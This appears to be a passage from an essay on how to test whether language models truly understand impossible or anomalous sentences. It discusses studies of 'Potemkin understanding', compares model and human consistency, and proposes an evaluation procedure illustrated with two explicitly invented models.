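Comparisons within one word class are more informative. "Snow" and "fire" both name physical things, nannies and boys are both people, and staying awake for five hours differs from staying awake for five years only in the unit of time. A model that distinguishes the items in each pair must have information about particular things and events, though it may have learned each fact separately, without a principle that connects them.

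To test whether a model's judgement reflects why something is impossible, a researcher can change the cause and check whether the judgement changes too. Some camper vans have refrigerators that run on a gas flame, so "Nora chilled the lemonade using a gas flame" makes sense there. A model whose judgement reflects why fire normally can't cool a drink should accept the sentence for such a van, but not for one that only has a gas stove. Lepori and colleagues suggest a related test with different kinds of physical violation. People's rankings of impossible events could serve as a standard.

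Researchers disagree about how abstract a world model has to be. One common view is that a principle should work the same way whatever it applies to. If Chicago or a painting is north of Ali, for example, it stays north when Ali turns around. But Studdiford and Lupyan's participants were right 64% of the time about distant places and 58% about nearby objects, so a standard that demands complete consistency would exclude people too.

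Studdiford and Lupyan also found artificial neurons that responded to a scenario's specific content and others that responded to its structure, then disrupted each group. The content-sensitive neurons contributed more to the resemblance between the models' answers and people's. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning, though their evidence about how people reason is indirect because they could intervene only on the models.

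### Mimics and Potemkin understanding

A mimic gives the right responses on a test by following a rule that would fail elsewhere. Training a chat model on thousands of nonsensical questions, each paired with a reply that objects, could produce one. The model would do well on similar questions, so flagging nonsense is weak evidence of understanding, however knowledgeable the objection sounds.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues explain why tests designed for people might miss a model that only mimics understanding. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will define it wrongly and write haikus with the same mistake. Because people misunderstand concepts in only a few regular ways, a small set of questions, which the researchers call a keystone, can be enough to detect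 these misunderstandings.

In their formal version, an interpretation f of a concept gives each possible example a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't, and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone S is a minimal set of examples for which:

if a person's f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model has Potemkin understanding of a concept if it applies the concept correctly to every keystone, the examples used to test whether a person understands it, but misapplies it to at least one other example. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which had impressive fronts with nothing behind them. A model might also pass tests built from anomalous sentences in experiments on human readers without understanding them, because the experiments' designers chose those sentences for people who already knew what things like laptops are.

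Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they misapplied a concept they had defined correctly.

| Task | Published rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
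| Produce an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first published rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so a score of 1 means guessing. In the best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

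A further test measured such contradictions directly by having each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later judge its own answer. The results varied widely between models. On a scale where 0 means no contradictions and 1 matches random guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini scored 0.03.

Mancoridis and colleagues say that no person would give this combination of right and wrong answers, but they support this with selected examples and didn't give the tasks to people. A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. It also criticises the doubled error rates, but mistakenly halves all three when only the first needs halving. The lack of a human comparison is the stronger objection, especially since Studdiford and Lupyan found that people also make inconsistent errors.

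Experiments that include people give less extreme results. *CogGym* (2026) repeated 15 published psychology experiments with new participants, whose average responses matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect linear match. Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses reached 0.62, so a strong recent model shares much of the human pattern, but less of it than another group of people does.

A follow-up, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, applied 491 concepts consistently. Consistency still varied widely, and the more consistent models tended to repeat more of a set of clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. In the fitted model, an increase of 0.2 in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, went with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. This pattern holds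 only between models, and only ten were tested. It could arise because a model can apply a wrong idea consistently. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads will also look consistent.

### A procedure for a verdict

Before testing a model, the researcher should write down the rival explanation and the wrong answers it predicts. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) did this by changing one condition in a problem so that the usual method no longer worked, then calculating the answer a model would get by using that method anyway. In the clearest case, seven of nine model configurations returned exactly that answer. On changed versions of problems they had solved in their original form, the weakest configuration failed 36% of the time and the strongest 3%.

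For anomalous sentences, the researcher can then take five steps:

1. Use new kinds of anomaly. If the model may have learned from violations of animacy, include physical impossibilities and false presuppositions.
2. Give every anomalous item a valid twin, and include valid items that look strange. A model that objects to anything unfamiliar will raise false alarms.
3. Put the odd sentence in a context that makes it sensible, and also in a lookalike context that uses similar words but leaves it senseless. For the lemonade, one context says that the van's refrigerator runs on a gas flame. The other says that the refrigerator is broken and a gas flame is burning on the stove.
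4. Compare the model's probabilities, internal states and answers with one another and with the correct labels. Agreement alone could mean that all three contain the same mistake.
5. Change the internal feature that seems to represent plausibility, and check whether the model's judgement changes more than it does after a random change of the same size.

People should judge the same items, at least in the first three steps. Otherwise we can't tell whether the model's mistakes differ from human ones.

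### Two invented models

Suppose a researcher applies the procedure to two chat models and a group of people, with 100 items for each result. The numbers are invented.

| Result | Model A | Model B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects familiar kinds of anomaly | 98% | 84% | 96% |
| Rejects new kinds of anomaly | 55% | 79% | 93% |
| Rejects valid but strange items | 40% | 8% | 7% |
| Accepts the odd sentence in a context that makes it sensible | 12% | 78% | 90% |
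| Accepts the odd sentence in the lookalike context | 10% | 21% | 9% |
| Answers match a linear probe's verdicts | 62% | 88% | – |
| Answer changes after a shift along the plausibility direction | 4% | 31% | – |
| Answer changes after a random shift | 3% | 4% | – |

Model A would rank first, even above people, on a test with only familiar anomalies. But it rejects new anomalies only 15 percentage points more often than valid items. With 100 items of each type, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 1 point to 29, so Model A may be doing little more than rejecting anything strange. Its acceptance of the odd sentence also differs by only 2 points between the two contexts, compared with 57 points for Model B.

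Suppose also that the probe is right about 90% of the items in both models and calls half of them senseless, so that chance agreement with the answers is 50%. Corrected for chance, the agreement is:

Model A: (0.62 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.24

Model B: (0.88 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.76

Model A's activations therefore contain information about plausibility that its answers mostly don't reflect. Shifting the activations along the plausibility direction has barely more effect than a random shift. The best explanation is that Model A has learned to reject familiar kinds of nonsense and unusual wording. Its answers are mimicry, but the model does have some information about what is possible.

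Model B's answers seem to depend on whether the event could happen in the situation described. They hold up for new anomalies and change with both the context and the intervention. But the intervention leaves more than two thirds of the answers unchanged, so other features must affect them too. Model B also accepts the odd sentence in the lookalike context more than twice as often as people do, which suggests that related words still cause some of its errors.

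These results don't show that Model B knows why the flame cools the lemonade. It could have learned from camping websites that gas refrigerators exist. The researcher could next add that all the coolant has leaked out of the refrigerator. If Model B knows how the flame cools the lemonade, it should reject the sentence again.
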